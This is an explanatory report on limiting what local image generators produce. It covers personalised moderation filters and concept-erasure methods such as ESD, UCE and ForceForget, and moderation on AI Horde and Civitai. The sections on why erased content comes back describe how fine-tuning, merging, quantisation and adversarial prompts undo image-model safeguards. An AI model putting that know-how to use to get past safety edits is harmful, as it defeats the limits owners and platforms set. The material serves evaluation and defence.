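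A rule matches words, and a picture contains none, so Ruth's rule would have to check the prompt or tags from an image-recognition program. She might block anything that mentions "spider", "tarantula" or "web". She could predict what the rule would block and see why it blocked something. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, interviewed 24 social media users, who generally found word filters easier to understand than sliders or categories but complained about having to think of every offensive word and its misspellings. Ruth's rule would miss "arachnid" and block "spider plant". If it checked only prompts, it would also miss a spider that the model added when asked for "an abandoned cellar".

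With the third method, Ruth writes a description for a vision-language model: "Block spiders, especially close-ups. Tiny or distant ones are fine." *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) gives a very similar filter as an example. A description takes a minute to write, requires no examples and covers tarantulas without naming them. However, it leaves the model to determine what counts as a close-up, and the model may classify the same picture differently on different runs.

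### What 37 non-programmers managed

In the 2024 comparison, 37 non-programmers had 15 minutes with each method to create a personalised moderation filter. Describing the content to a language model produced the best filters, but participants didn't always prefer that method, and their choice of starting method depended on the context. The time limit may have favoured descriptions, since a classifier trained on labels usually improves with more of them.

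The later *Promptimizer* paper offers a reason for the mixed preferences. People often start with only a vague idea of what they want to avoid. They can judge an example immediately, as Ruth can with a particular cobweb, but struggle to put the general principle into words.

All three methods were hard to refine afterwards. Someone who has labelled examples can only label more, which becomes tedious, and cannot see what caused a mistake. Someone with a rule has to turn a specific complaint into a word or pattern that doesn't block too much else. Participants who had written descriptions tried to fix them by pasting in examples or writing instructions that resembled rules, so Wang and colleagues saw people combining the methods without being told to. Knowing when to use each method is therefore more useful than comparing the three. Labels seem most useful at the start, before the owner can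 say what she wants.

### Promptimizer: from first examples to correction

Promptimizer is a system for building and correcting a filter in this way. It was designed for text comments, but Ruth could use the same steps with a model that reads images.

The user begins with a short description. The system turns it into a prompt containing an overall description, a list of things to catch, a list of things to leave alone and up to four examples. The language model judges each item five times, in batches whose order changes, and the system uses the majority verdict. When the five verdicts disagree, the description is probably ambiguous, so the system asks the user to label the item. For example, it might ask Ruth to label an empty web, a spider-shaped brooch and a crab. She keeps the web and the crab and blocks the brooch, and the system adds "empty webs" to the list of things to leave alone.

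A week later, the filter lets through a monster with a human face and eight thin, jointed legs. Ruth selects this mistake, and the system suggests why she might have wanted the monster blocked. She edits one of the reasons to read "the legs are what frighten me". The system then proposes changes to the prompt, each adding or rewriting one list entry, and tests them on everything she has labelled. Suppose "any creature with jointed legs" fixes three mistakes but blocks five harmless crabs, while "long, thin jointed legs seen close up" fixes two and blocks nothing new. She can choose the second and see exactly what changed. If she had dozens of mistakes, she could instead ask the system to group them and correct a common pattern.

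Wang and colleagues tested this with 16 social media users, mostly graduate students. Each participant chose one of two tasks, catching political hate speech or finding comments that shared cultural knowledge about food. Each then labelled 200 YouTube comments: 20 to build the filter, 80 to check it for mistakes and 100 for the final test. Participants made three rounds of corrections with Promptimizer and also reviewed a filter that ProTeGi, an automatic program, had refined using only their labels.

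All 16 preferred making corrections with Promptimizer, although they found it fairly demanding. They rated its changes as easier to understand and its filters as more accurate. On the test comments, however, the finished filters performed about equally well. (The published averages must contain an error, because the F1 scores are higher than both precision and recall, which is impossible. The exact figures are therefore unreliable.)

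The researchers suggest that participants may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, which would barely change the results of a test of 100 comments. Participants may also have overrated filters they had worked on themselves. The first explanation would matter a lot to Ruth, since an F1 score counts a missed tarantula close-up and a missed brooch equally. But the study can't show which explanation is right, so the evidence for Promptimizer is about control and understanding rather than accuracy.

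For a longer trial, the team built the method into Puffin, a tool for managing YouTube comments. Ten creators, with audiences from under 500 to over a million subscribers, used it for three weeks. They made 41 filters, 23 to catch unwanted comments, such as spam and personal attacks, and 18 to find welcome ones, such as video ideas. One creator realised while labelling that he didn't have clear preferences. Filters worked poorly when the right decision depended on something outside the comment, such as what happened in the video. Six of the ten were still using Puffin or wanted to continue. The creators had to make a filter every week and review its decisions every other day, so the trial offers little evidence of how much upkeep people would do on their own.

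*Agile Deliberation* (2025) provides the closest evidence for images. Its system first helps the user split a concept into parts, which for Ruth might be real spiders, cartoon spiders, webs and spider-like monsters. It then shows her borderline images and adjusts an image classifier to her answers. In 18 sessions of 90 minutes each, F1 scores were 7.5% higher than with an automatic method of splitting the concept and more than 3% higher than when people worked through the concept by hand. Participants also reported a clearer understanding of what they wanted and less mental effort. The gain over working by hand is small, and 90 minutes is a long time to spend on one filter, but a phobia might justify the time.

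### Categories that are too coarse

Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed 12 people who found ordinary online content distressing because of phobias, trauma or other experiences. Several described triggers much more specific than any category a platform offers. One woman with a phobia of jewellery reacted worst to piercings, and her reaction also depended on the material and contact with skin. A person with a phobia of centipedes, who had once thrown and broken a phone on seeing one, also reacted to a picture of brain coral in a child's book because the pattern looked similar. This person found Reddit's "not safe for work" tag useless because it could refer to anything.

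Blocking a whole category can also hide things people want to see. The woman with the jewellery phobia wanted to join discussions about the phobia without seeing pictures that triggered it. A man with an eating disorder wanted to see his friends at restaurants but not their food, so blocking restaurant photos would have cut him off from their social life.

Personal settings don't solve this if they cover only broad categories. A user profile like those of Lei and colleagues can ban violence or sexual content, but those bans don't block spiders. Ruth's filter has to start from her own description or examples.

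### Changing a picture instead of hiding it

Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built a browser extension, DIY-MOD, that alters only the distressing part of a post. The user describes a sensitivity in a chat, and the system asks follow-up questions, such as whether all jewellery is a problem or only some types. The user also specifies how strong the sensitivity is, whether the filter covers text, images or both, and whether the filter lasts a day, a week or indefinitely.

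When a post matches, DIY-MOD can blur or cover part of the picture, paint the object out, shrink it, replace it with something harmless, or redraw it in another style, such as an impressionist painting. A vision-language model predicts which changes will suit the user, and the system typically tries the best three. It then scores the results on how natural they look, how well they preserve the original meaning and how safe they are likely to feel to the user. It subtracts points if a change trivialises something serious, for example by turning a war photograph into a cartoon.

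Fifteen people tried the extension on their own Reddit feeds for about an hour. They reported more control over what they saw, but some saw no matching posts. In a second study, 12 of them compared pairs of altered posts chosen to match their sensitivities. They preferred the system's first choice to another highly ranked option 63% of the time for images and 79% for text, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

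The participants' reasons are more useful than these percentages. Blurring sometimes made people curious about what was underneath, or left them to imagine it. One participant wanted the whole scene covered for a severe trigger. Participants tended to prefer painting the object out or redrawing it when the rest of the picture mattered. A filter for Ruth should therefore not blur pictures the way InvokeAI's checker does, because a blurred shape with eight legs could still frighten her.

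In a sample the researchers checked, about 89% of the extension's image edits had worked, and about 7% of the images it altered hadn't matched the user's filter. If Ruth relied on editing alone, roughly one in nine attempts to remove a spider might fail, so she would want the classifier to check the edited picture again before she saw it.

Ruth also has less need for editing than someone reading a feed. Painting the food out of a friend's restaurant photo preserves the news about the friend, but Ruth can discard a generated picture and make another in seconds. Editing would mainly help with a picture she has spent a long time getting right. It would also have fewer drawbacks for her than in a feed, where readers need a label showing what has changed and the person who posted the picture may object, because her pictures are invented and have no other author.

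### The work of setting up a filter

For their interviews, Jhaver and colleagues built a mock feed with a word filter, an on-off switch for "toxicity" and two kinds of slider. Participants often couldn't tell what "toxicity" meant or how one level of a slider differed from the next. Many found examples helpful, but one pointed out that with examples you "have to see the things that you didn't want to see". Another was uncomfortable typing a slur into a word filter.

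Several participants thought the whole task was too much work. One used social media to relax during lunch breaks and didn't want to spend them configuring it. Effort also raised expectations. Another participant said the more time she put into curating her feed, the more unwanted posts irritated her. Others were willing to do the work because they thought no general policy would fit their preferences. The researchers recruited people who were likely to know or benefit from these tools, so the interviews don't show how common these burdens are.

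Users can reduce the work by starting from someone else's filter. Jhaver's participants suggested ready-made word lists and a way to see which words their friends had blocked. DIY-MOD lets users export a filter as a file, and one participant was keen to give hers to a parent with the same phobia. Some participants considered their filters too private to share, since a list of what frightens or upsets someone reveals a lot about them.

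### From a feed to a local generator

The findings about people's preferences should carry over to a local generator. Ruth will be just as unsure about cobwebs whether a stranger posted them or her own computer drew them, and will find labeling spiders just as unpleasant. Borderline examples and small, readable corrections should help her for the same reasons they helped social media users.

The fear of missing something matters much less with an image model than on a feed. Many of Jhaver's participants avoided strict filters because they might hide important posts, and one who had received rape threats wanted to see threatening messages as a warning. Nobody sends Ruth messages through her image model. If a strict filter blocks 150 harmless pictures out of 1,000 and each takes six seconds to replace, she loses 15 minutes. She can therefore set a much lower threshold for blocking than she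 would on a feed.

Context is also less of a problem for Ruth's program than for a comment filter. Judging a comment may require knowing who wrote it, because a word that is an insult from a stranger can be friendly within a group. It may also require seeing the rest of the thread or the video. For a generated picture, most of the relevant context is in the prompt and the picture, and the program has both. Rules may also work better, because nobody is inventing new spellings to get past her filter.

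It is less certain that a written description would still beat the other methods. The 2024 comparison concerned social media moderation, and Puffin used a version of GPT-4 that ran on OpenAI's computers. A smaller model on a home graphics card might judge pictures less reliably. Puffin also cost an estimated $20 to $30 per creator per week in fees. Ruth would pay no fees, but with a slow reasoning model, five verdicts on one picture could take more than a minute.

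Wang and colleagues suggest training a small, fast classifier on a large model's labels. Ruth could leave the large model running overnight to label a few thousand pictures according to her corrected description, then train the simple CLIP classifier on the results. The classifier would repeat the large model's mistakes, so she would still need to correct it now and then. But it would check each new picture almost instantly, and she could build it without looking at thousands of pictures of spiders.

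## Checkpoints chosen or edited to leave content out

Ruth's classifier can discard a picture of a spider only after the image model has generated it. She could instead look for or make a checkpoint that seldom generates spiders. The limit would then be in the weights, so she would have no extra program to run and fewer blocked pictures to replace.

### Four kinds of restrained checkpoint

When a download page describes a model as "safe", its maker may have done any of four quite different things.

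The developer may have filtered the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0 by leaving out explicit images. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, report that this training took 150,000 hours of graphics-card time. They also ran the 4,703 I2P prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of version 1.4's pictures and 417 of version 2.0's. Some users complained that the filtering had made the pictures worse.

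Someone may instead have fine-tuned a finished model towards acceptable output, rewarding it for harmless pictures. ForceForget, a method from 2026, does this.

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that the model no longer readily produces one chosen kind of content. It takes far less computation than training a new model, so an individual can do it.

Community models for anime and cartoon pictures often use rating tags. Their makers keep adult material in the training data but add a rating to each caption, so that users can request a rating in the prompt. Pony Diffusion V6 XL, for example, recognises the tags "rating_safe", "rating_questionable" and "rating_explicit". An owner can add the safe tag to every prompt and put the explicit one in the negative prompt. This is convenient for people whose limits vary from one picture to the next. But the model can still draw everything it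 learned, so a rating tag works more like a written instruction than like removing content from the model. It also covers only what the ratings measure, so it can't exclude other subjects, such as spiders.

### How Erased Stable Diffusion works

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, trains the effect of a negative prompt into the model. To erase "spider", the program makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. At each training step, the copy in training starts drawing a spider and stops while the picture is still noisy. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that half-finished picture twice, once for the prompt "spider" and once for an empty prompt. The program combines the two predictions into a target:

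target = e_empty − η × (e_spider − e_empty)

Here η sets the strength of the erasure. The program adjusts the copy being trained so that its prediction for "spider" moves closer to the target, and repeats this 1,000 times. The method needs no training pictures, so Ruth would only have to type the word.

Suppose again that one number measures how strongly a prediction leans towards the unwanted content. The empty prompt scores 0.1 for spiders and "spider" scores 1.0. With η = 1, the target is 0.1 − (1.0 − 0.1) = −0.8. If training reaches that target and doesn't change the empty prompt's score, ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 0.1 + 7.5 × (−0.8 − 0.1) = −6.65 for the prompt "spider". The original model gives 6.85, so the prompt now pushes the picture away from spiders instead of towards them.

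The target follows from a rule about probabilities:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c|x)^η

P_old(x) is the original model's probability of producing picture x, and P_old(c|x) is the probability that x shows the concept c. For example, the original model might be equally likely to produce a picture of a tarantula and one of a teapot, where the probability of showing a spider is 0.9 for the tarantula and 0.01 for the teapot. The edited model is then 90 times less likely to produce the tarantula than the teapot if η = 1, and 729,000 times less likely if η = 3.

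The effect also depends on which weights the program trains. The ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, which link words to parts of the picture. It suits removing an artist's style, which mostly appears when the prompt names the artist. The ESD-u version changes the remaining layers and weakens the visual concept whatever the prompt. Ruth would need ESD-u, since her model adds spiders to "an abandoned cellar" even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

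A stronger setting removes more of the concept and does more damage to everything else. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths and had a classifier try to recognise ordinary objects in the edited models' pictures:

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Drop in recognition of ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from the weakest setting to the strongest removes about half of the nudity that was left, at nearly five times the damage.

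Their tests on objects are closer to Ruth's case. They made ten models, each with one kind of object erased. Before the edits, the classifier recognised the objects in 78.2% of pictures on average. Afterwards, it recognised the erased object in 12.6% and the other nine in 63.2%. Results varied widely between objects. Erasing French horns removed them almost completely but lowered recognition of the other objects to 49.4%. Erasing churches mostly failed, because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. Erasing spiders might likewise remove the hairy body and leave the legs, which are what frighten Ruth.

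### Calculating the edit directly

ESD reaches its new weights through many small corrections. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, a method that finds new weights with a single calculation. UCE changes only two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One turns a word's embedding into a key, which determines where in the picture the word has influence. The other turns the embedding into a value, which determines what the word contributes there.

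The user supplies a list of concepts to erase, a harmless substitute for each, and a list of concepts to keep. Ruth might replace "spider" with "animal" and keep "crab", "beetle" and "cobweb". For the value matrix, the program looks for the new matrix W that minimises

Σ_erase |W c − v*|² + Σ_keep |W c − W_old c|²

Here c is a concept's embedding, W_old is the original matrix, and v* is the value that W_old gives the substitute. The first sum is small when "spider" produces the value for "animal". The second is small when "crab" still produces the value for "crab". As with fitting a straight line through points, the best answer has an exact formula, known as a closed form:

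W = (Σ_erase v* cᵀ + Σ_keep W_old c cᵀ) × (Σ_erase c cᵀ + Σ_keep c cᵀ)⁻¹

The program does the same for the key matrix. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

UCE erased 100 artists' styles with little loss of image quality. The images' measured distance from real photographs, where lower is better, rose from 14.5 to 15.1. With 500 artists erased, it rose to 72.4. The method works best when the unwanted content depends on particular words, as an artist's style does. It is much less effective against violence or nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

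Some methods combine calculation with training. MACE calculates part of the edit and also trains a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, for each concept. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that MACE can erase up to 100 concepts this way but requires a lot of computation.

Owners of newer models have fewer ready-made options. According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), the original ESD method is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model. Flow-matching models predict a velocity, the direction in which the picture should change, instead of the noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD adapted to these models, which steers the velocity away from the concept and weakens the attention to the concept's name.

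### ForceForget: rewarding acceptable pictures

Han and Li (2026) argue in *ForceForget* that erasure often removes too much. A model edited to remove nudity may also draw people badly or fail to follow the harmless parts of a prompt. They therefore use reinforcement learning. The model makes pictures, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely.

The training prompts are four words: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". A classifier gives each picture a "neutral" score and a "porn" score, and the safety reward is the neutral score minus twice the porn score. A picture with a neutral score of 0.7 and a porn score of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.1, while one with scores of 0.95 and 0.05 gets 0.85.

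With this reward alone, the model would gradually stop following its prompts, so Han and Li add a second. A captioning model describes the picture, perhaps as "a nude woman with blond hair". The program deletes the sexual words and uses CLIP to measure how well the picture matches the remaining text, "a woman with blond hair". It also rewards a match with a fixed description of a clothed person, to keep training from drifting towards arbitrary pictures. Training takes about 12 hours of graphics-card time.

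Han and Li tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with all 4,703 I2P prompts, using the NudeNet detector. Their main count includes feet, bellies and armpits, which make up nearly half of the original model's total, so the table also gives the count without them.

| Model | Body parts detected | Without feet, bellies and armpits | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 810 | 435 | 19.6 |
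| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (filtered data) | 485 | 191 | – |
| ESD | 133 | 65 | 23.6 |
| MACE | 117 | 24 | 24.0 |
| ForceForget | 38 | 10 | 26.7 |

ForceForget removed the most content, but its ordinary pictures were further from real photographs than those of ESD or MACE. It sometimes produces poor or cartoonish images, which Han and Li call a known side effect of this kind of training. It could still draw people, and a face recogniser identified the right celebrity in 90.7% of its portraits, the second-best result among the methods compared.

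On the violence prompts, a version trained against both nudity and violence reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 34.4% to 12.1%, compared with 11.2% for MACE. Han and Li warn that the method may overcorrect mild prompts and undercorrect extreme ones because it applies the same strength to every prompt.

Because ForceForget is a LoRA, an owner can load it on top of a closely related model. Without retraining, it raised the share of safe pictures Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced for the sexual I2P prompts from 78.3% to 99.2%. Stable Diffusion XL needed its own training run, and the method does not work with FLUX models without further changes.

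### Disciplined Diffusion: a layer around the model

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the problem that erasure damages ordinary pictures. Its system runs alongside the image model rather than editing the checkpoint, so owners can switch it off as easily as they could an output filter.

The system first compares the prompt's embedding with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts. It uses the 11 nearest examples because a single match can be misleading. The closest match to one borderline prompt, about a man licking a woman's hair, was an explicit concept, but the system correctly allowed the prompt after comparing it with the wider group.

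If the prompt looks harmful, the system generates a provisional picture and divides it into patches. It disturbs each patch in turn and measures how far the picture's similarity to the harmful concept falls. A large fall means that the patch contains some of the unwanted content. The system then blurs those patches and leaves the rest alone. (That is the written description. The sample pictures apparently show fully clothed figures in new compositions, which blurring could not produce.)

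Zhang and colleagues tested the models on four sets of prompts: 931 nudity prompts from I2P, two sets written to get past filters, and 56,000 explicit prompts. Disciplined Diffusion removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the body parts that a detector found in the original model's pictures, while ESD removed 63.9% to 85.3%. On ordinary captions, Disciplined Diffusion scored 24.45 for how well its pictures matched their prompts, compared with 24.56 for the original model and 23.97 for ESD.

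Other results in the same paper are weaker. When the researchers varied the threshold for calling a prompt harmful, 14% to 24% of the adversarial prompts still produced images that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged as harmful. The checker raises many false alarms, which may partly explain the weaker results. But in a test of the system's components, the full version removed 92.8% of nudity on a prompt set where the main result is 99.5%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The threshold test also used only harmful prompts, so it gives no false positive rate.

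Both papers report a "nudity removal rate", but they define it differently. Zhang and colleagues measure how many body parts disappeared relative to the original model, so the original scores zero. Han and Li measure the share of pictures that the detector classifies as safe. By their measure, unedited Stable Diffusion XL already scores 94.6% on I2P, so a high score on a model page may have little to do with the edit.

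### Why erased content can come back

Erasure can be shallow because most methods start from a word, while the model's knowledge of the concept is spread across the network. *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared existing methods and found that most of the edited models still drew recognisable churches after "church" had supposedly been erased, and that rewording a request often brought erased content back.

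Because of the same entanglement, erasing unwanted content also removes some wanted content. Models edited to erase nudity still showed the person who should have stayed in the picture only 61% to 90% of the time, depending on the method.

Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for hobbyists, who often train a model further on a style or character they like. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested what harmless fine-tuning does to an edited model. In one test, the researchers erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often the unwanted content appeared before and after fine-tuning.

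| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

These results show that an owner can undo most of ESD's erasure by accident, although the ESD paper claimed that nobody could circumvent it, even with access to the weights. UCE held up much better, perhaps because it edits only the cross-attention layers. But its stability on unsafe content means little, since about two thirds of those pictures were unsafe to begin with.

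Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model to find out why this happens. They proved a lower limit on how strongly fine-tuning pulls the weights back towards the erased concept:

pull ≥ 2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

Here α is close to 1 when the training picture contains little noise and close to 0 when it is nearly all noise. γ measures the overlap between the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights and those that encode the erased concept. With α = 0.75 and γ = 0.04, the pull is at least 0.2. This lower bound is zero only if there is no overlap or no noise, and some overlap is likely in a large network. The proof doesn't cover real image models, but its result fits the experiments.

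Ruth's own drawings of beetles and dungeons could overlap considerably with the erased concept of spiders. If she fine-tunes her spider-free model on them, it might even produce spiders again without her asking for them. In one of the experiments, researchers had erased cars from a model, but after fine-tuning it produced a car in response to "a photo of an airplane".

Merging can have a similar effect. Hobbyists often combine two checkpoints by averaging their weights. If only one contains the edit, an equal average keeps only half of the change. The scores of real networks don't average as neatly as their weights, but in the earlier example the score for "spider" would be roughly halfway between −0.8 and 1.0, or 0.1, the same as for an empty prompt. If the unedited model contributed 70%, the score would be about 0.46, and guidance would again push towards spiders.

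Casper and colleagues list merging and quantisation among the changes that can weaken a model's safety. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely so that a large model fits on modest hardware. Many people who run models at home use quantised files, so test results for the full-size model may not apply to theirs.

### Whether filtered training data holds better

The best evidence for filtering training data comes from language models. Developers have tried to make these models "unlearn" dangerous subjects after training, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. By contrast, Casper and colleagues cite models trained on filtered data, including those in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), that withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

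This is probably because unlearning mostly suppresses what a model knows, and a little training can uncover it. If the model never saw the material, someone has to find it and train the model on it from scratch. That is still not a high barrier, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they consider it unclear how hard the training material would be to obtain.

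Filtering seems to work better on large bodies of technical knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons, than on simple behaviour such as toxic language. Results also depend on how the developer filters the data. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed. A filtered model can also use information from outside its training data. The model in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer.

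*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* (2025) examines a proposal to remove all pictures of children from the training data of image models. It tests whether a filtered model can still produce a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Current detectors missed some children in the dataset, and fine-tuning could restore the concept even after perfect filtering. The paper concludes that filtering gave open-weight models no protection and made them worse at producing innocent pictures of children.

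Image models may differ because a visual concept is easier to learn from a few examples than a technical subject. A model can also combine things it learned separately, which may be partly why Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced nudity. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on attractive, harmless pictures, and it also became less safe.

Most content people want to keep off their own machines, such as gore, nudity and insults, is closer to the cases where filtering works poorly. A model trained on filtered data can still be a good choice for someone who wants fewer accidental nudes. But a parent can't infer much about gore from researchers' finding that filtering was durable for weapons-related biology.

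### What a downloader can check

The maker should at least state on the download page which of the four methods they used, what content it targets, and which version of the model they tested. If the maker only writes "safe", the word may refer to a bundled filter that the user's own program never loads.

Even a detailed claim is hard to check from the file. Casper and colleagues describe research tools for inferring from the weights which model a checkpoint descends from, or whether two models were trained independently. These could show that a model presented as new and "safe" is related to an unfiltered one, but not whether an edit works. Cryptographic records could in principle prove how a developer trained a model. Without such a record, the downloader has to trust the developer's account of the training data.

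Testing the output is more practical. Ruth could generate 300 pictures from the kinds of prompts she normally uses, including cellars and forests, and have her classifier look for spiders. If the classifier rarely misses a spider and finds none, she can be about 95% confident that the true rate on such prompts is below 1%, because the 95% upper limit on the rate after n clean pictures is roughly 3/n. She should also run the same prompts through the original model. If that model produces only one spider in 300 pictures, the edited model's clean result is weak evidence that the edit worked.

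She would then need prompts that name spiders or describe them in other words, to see whether the concept is weaker. Prompts for crabs, cobwebs and octopuses would show what else the edit has damaged. If she plans to start from existing pictures, she should test that separately. Han and Li found that when the starting picture contained nudity, ForceForget gave safe results 96.4% of the time, while five other erased models did so less than 30% of the time.

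Ruth should repeat these tests after any fine-tuning, merging or quantisation. Developers could do some of this testing before release and publish results for modified versions of their models as well as the originals, but they rarely do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

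## Limits set by communities: volunteer networks and model hubs

Ruth's limits apply to one computer that only she uses. When people share computers or model files, they have to decide whose limits apply to whom. On AI Horde, the volunteer network from the first section, people share computing power, so most limits concern what each volunteer's machine will generate. Civitai is a website where people publish checkpoints, LoRAs and pictures, and its owners have to decide what visitors can see and download.

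### What a volunteer can set

According to AI Horde's glossary, a central server queues requests for volunteers' computers, called workers. Workers earn points called kudos for finished jobs, and people with more kudos get their requests done sooner. People without an account can still use the network, but at the lowest priority.

Each volunteer has a configuration file. AI Horde's *bridge_data_fields* describes its settings, and these are the ones that affect content:

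| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| nsfw | When off, the worker receives no requests for adult images |
| censor_nsfw | Censors adult images that the worker makes anyway (works only when "nsfw" is off) |
| blacklist | The worker declines any job whose prompt contains a listed word |
| censorlist | A listed word turns on the adult filter, even on a worker that accepts adult requests |
| image_models_to_load, image_models_to_skip | Determine which checkpoints the worker offers; one option loads all "SFW" (safe for work) models |
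| allow_img2img | Determines whether the worker accepts jobs that start from an existing picture |
| allow_lora | Determines whether the worker accepts jobs that use LoRAs |

The blacklist rejects a prompt before the volunteer's computer starts work, so a refusal wastes no electricity and another worker can take the job. The censor checks the finished picture, when the electricity has been used. But a blacklist, like Ruth's word rule, misses synonyms and blocks some harmless prompts.

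The censorlist suits volunteers who accept adult images but not on every subject. dbzer0 describes its entries as concepts that never belong in a pornographic prompt. If a volunteer listed the names of politicians, the worker would still generate images of them, but with the adult filter on.

The LoRA setting is easy to overlook. A worker that accepts LoRAs downloads whichever one a job specifies, so the volunteer's computer may run files the volunteer has never heard of. A volunteer who has carefully picked restrained checkpoints should probably leave the setting off.

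### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose Tom lends the network his graphics card when he isn't using it. He has turned off adult images, turned on the censor, and blacklisted "gore". Lena, a stranger, wants two pictures of "a wounded knight resting in a forest".

Lena types this into one of the many programs that connect to the network. The program sends the server her prompt, the number of pictures, the checkpoint she wants and a key that identifies her account. A filter that withholds sexual or suggestive images is off unless she requests it. For extra kudos, she can also choose or exclude particular workers.

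The network checks the prompt before passing it to a volunteer. If the prompt seems to ask for forbidden material, the network flags the account and logs the request, which dbzer0 hoped would make people hesitate. Lena's prompt is harmless, so the server splits her request into two jobs, which may go to different volunteers. Tom's computer can take one of them because it has the right checkpoint and the prompt contains no word on his blacklist. A volunteer who had blacklisted "wounded" would never receive the job. Workers can't see who made a request, so Tom can't set stricter limits for children than for adults.

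After a picture is generated, software decides whether to censor it. AI Horde's *safety*, a page of documentation for the network's programming library, shows the order of the checks. If a classifier has identified the picture as child sexual abuse material, the program censors it immediately. Otherwise, it checks four optional rules, on adult content, hate speech, violence and self-harm. All four are on by default, but volunteers can set only the adult content rule in their configuration file.

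Lena also has to trust Tom. When dbzer0 announced the adult filter's return, dbzer0 warned volunteers that it would use some of their graphics memory, so at that time the filter ran on the volunteers' own machines. A dishonest volunteer could send back anything, and AI Horde's glossary describes one attack in which a group of workers returns hate speech instead of the requested result. Moderators can take such workers out of service, but only after somebody has seen the output.

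### The rule that applies to everyone

If 45 of 50 volunteers refuse to generate adult images, the other five still generate them, and requesters wait longer. That is reasonable for adult content, on which volunteers disagree. To keep a kind of image off the network altogether, the operators need a rule that no volunteer or requester can change.

AI Horde prohibits generated child sexual abuse material. Unlike the library's optional rules, this rule has no on-off setting. dbzer0 made it at the start, when it was unclear whether generating such material for personal use was illegal, and chose to be cautious. Since volunteers can change the software on their own computers, the network has good reason to check prompts centrally as well.

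Enforcing even this one rule has taken dbzer0 weeks of work. In *What About Paid Services on Top of the AI Horde?*, dbzer0 explains that an open service can't control who uses it without giving up its openness or taking on so much moderation that it would have to close. A long list of shared rules would therefore be hard to enforce, and leaving most decisions to volunteers keeps the central work manageable.

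### Accounts for schools and the list of approved models

AI Horde gives some accounts an educator role, meant for teachers and educational institutions. The adult filter is optional for other users, but administrators require it for every request from an educator account, so teachers and pupils cannot turn it off from within the account. The network may also feature educators' accounts so that other users can donate kudos to them.

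A teacher could give the class a shared key, which lets students generate text and images but not manage the account. Since the key identifies the teacher's account, the filter should apply to the students' requests too. But the filter covers only sexual and suggestive images, so a class studying the First World War could still get gruesome ones. A school that wants more control can set up a private Horde that has its own workers and users and shares nothing with the public one.

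The approved model list also limits what the network can generate. Workers may offer only the image checkpoints on the list, and only the exact files. The list stores a hash for each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file, so an edited copy of an approved checkpoint doesn't count as approved. Trusted volunteers can get a "customizer" role that lets them offer other image models if the models' licences allow it.

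According to the glossary, the lists exist for reproducibility, so that the same request uses the same model wherever it runs. A model's place on a list is therefore weak evidence that it is restrained in what it generates, and the option to load all "safe for work" models would make little sense if every listed model were. The rule for text models is looser, since volunteers can offer unlisted ones but earn far fewer kudos for them.

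### Civitai's ratings and its two sites

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 231,252 models and more than 40 million pictures on Civitai. Of the models, 9,948 were standalone checkpoints, and the rest were adapters such as LoRAs, which are not complete models. Civitai gives each picture one of five "browsing levels", from PG to XXX, loosely based on American film ratings. Visitors choose which levels to see.

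Automatic classifiers and human reviewers assign the ratings. Site members help through a game called Knights of New Order, which Civitai counts as one layer of its moderation. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the site's weekly updates, players at the lowest paid rank have earned 100 gold per correct vote since November. 400 gold buys one unit of Buzz, the site's currency. Creators can raise the rating of their own pictures immediately, but Civitai reviews any request to lower one. This makes sense if underrating an explicit picture does more harm than overrating a mild one.

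In April 2026, Civitai made civitai.com its safe-for-work site and moved mature content to civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Browsing levels still matter on civitai.red, but ticking R, X or XXX on civitai.com had no effect, and in August the site hid the browsing-level control from its mobile menu.

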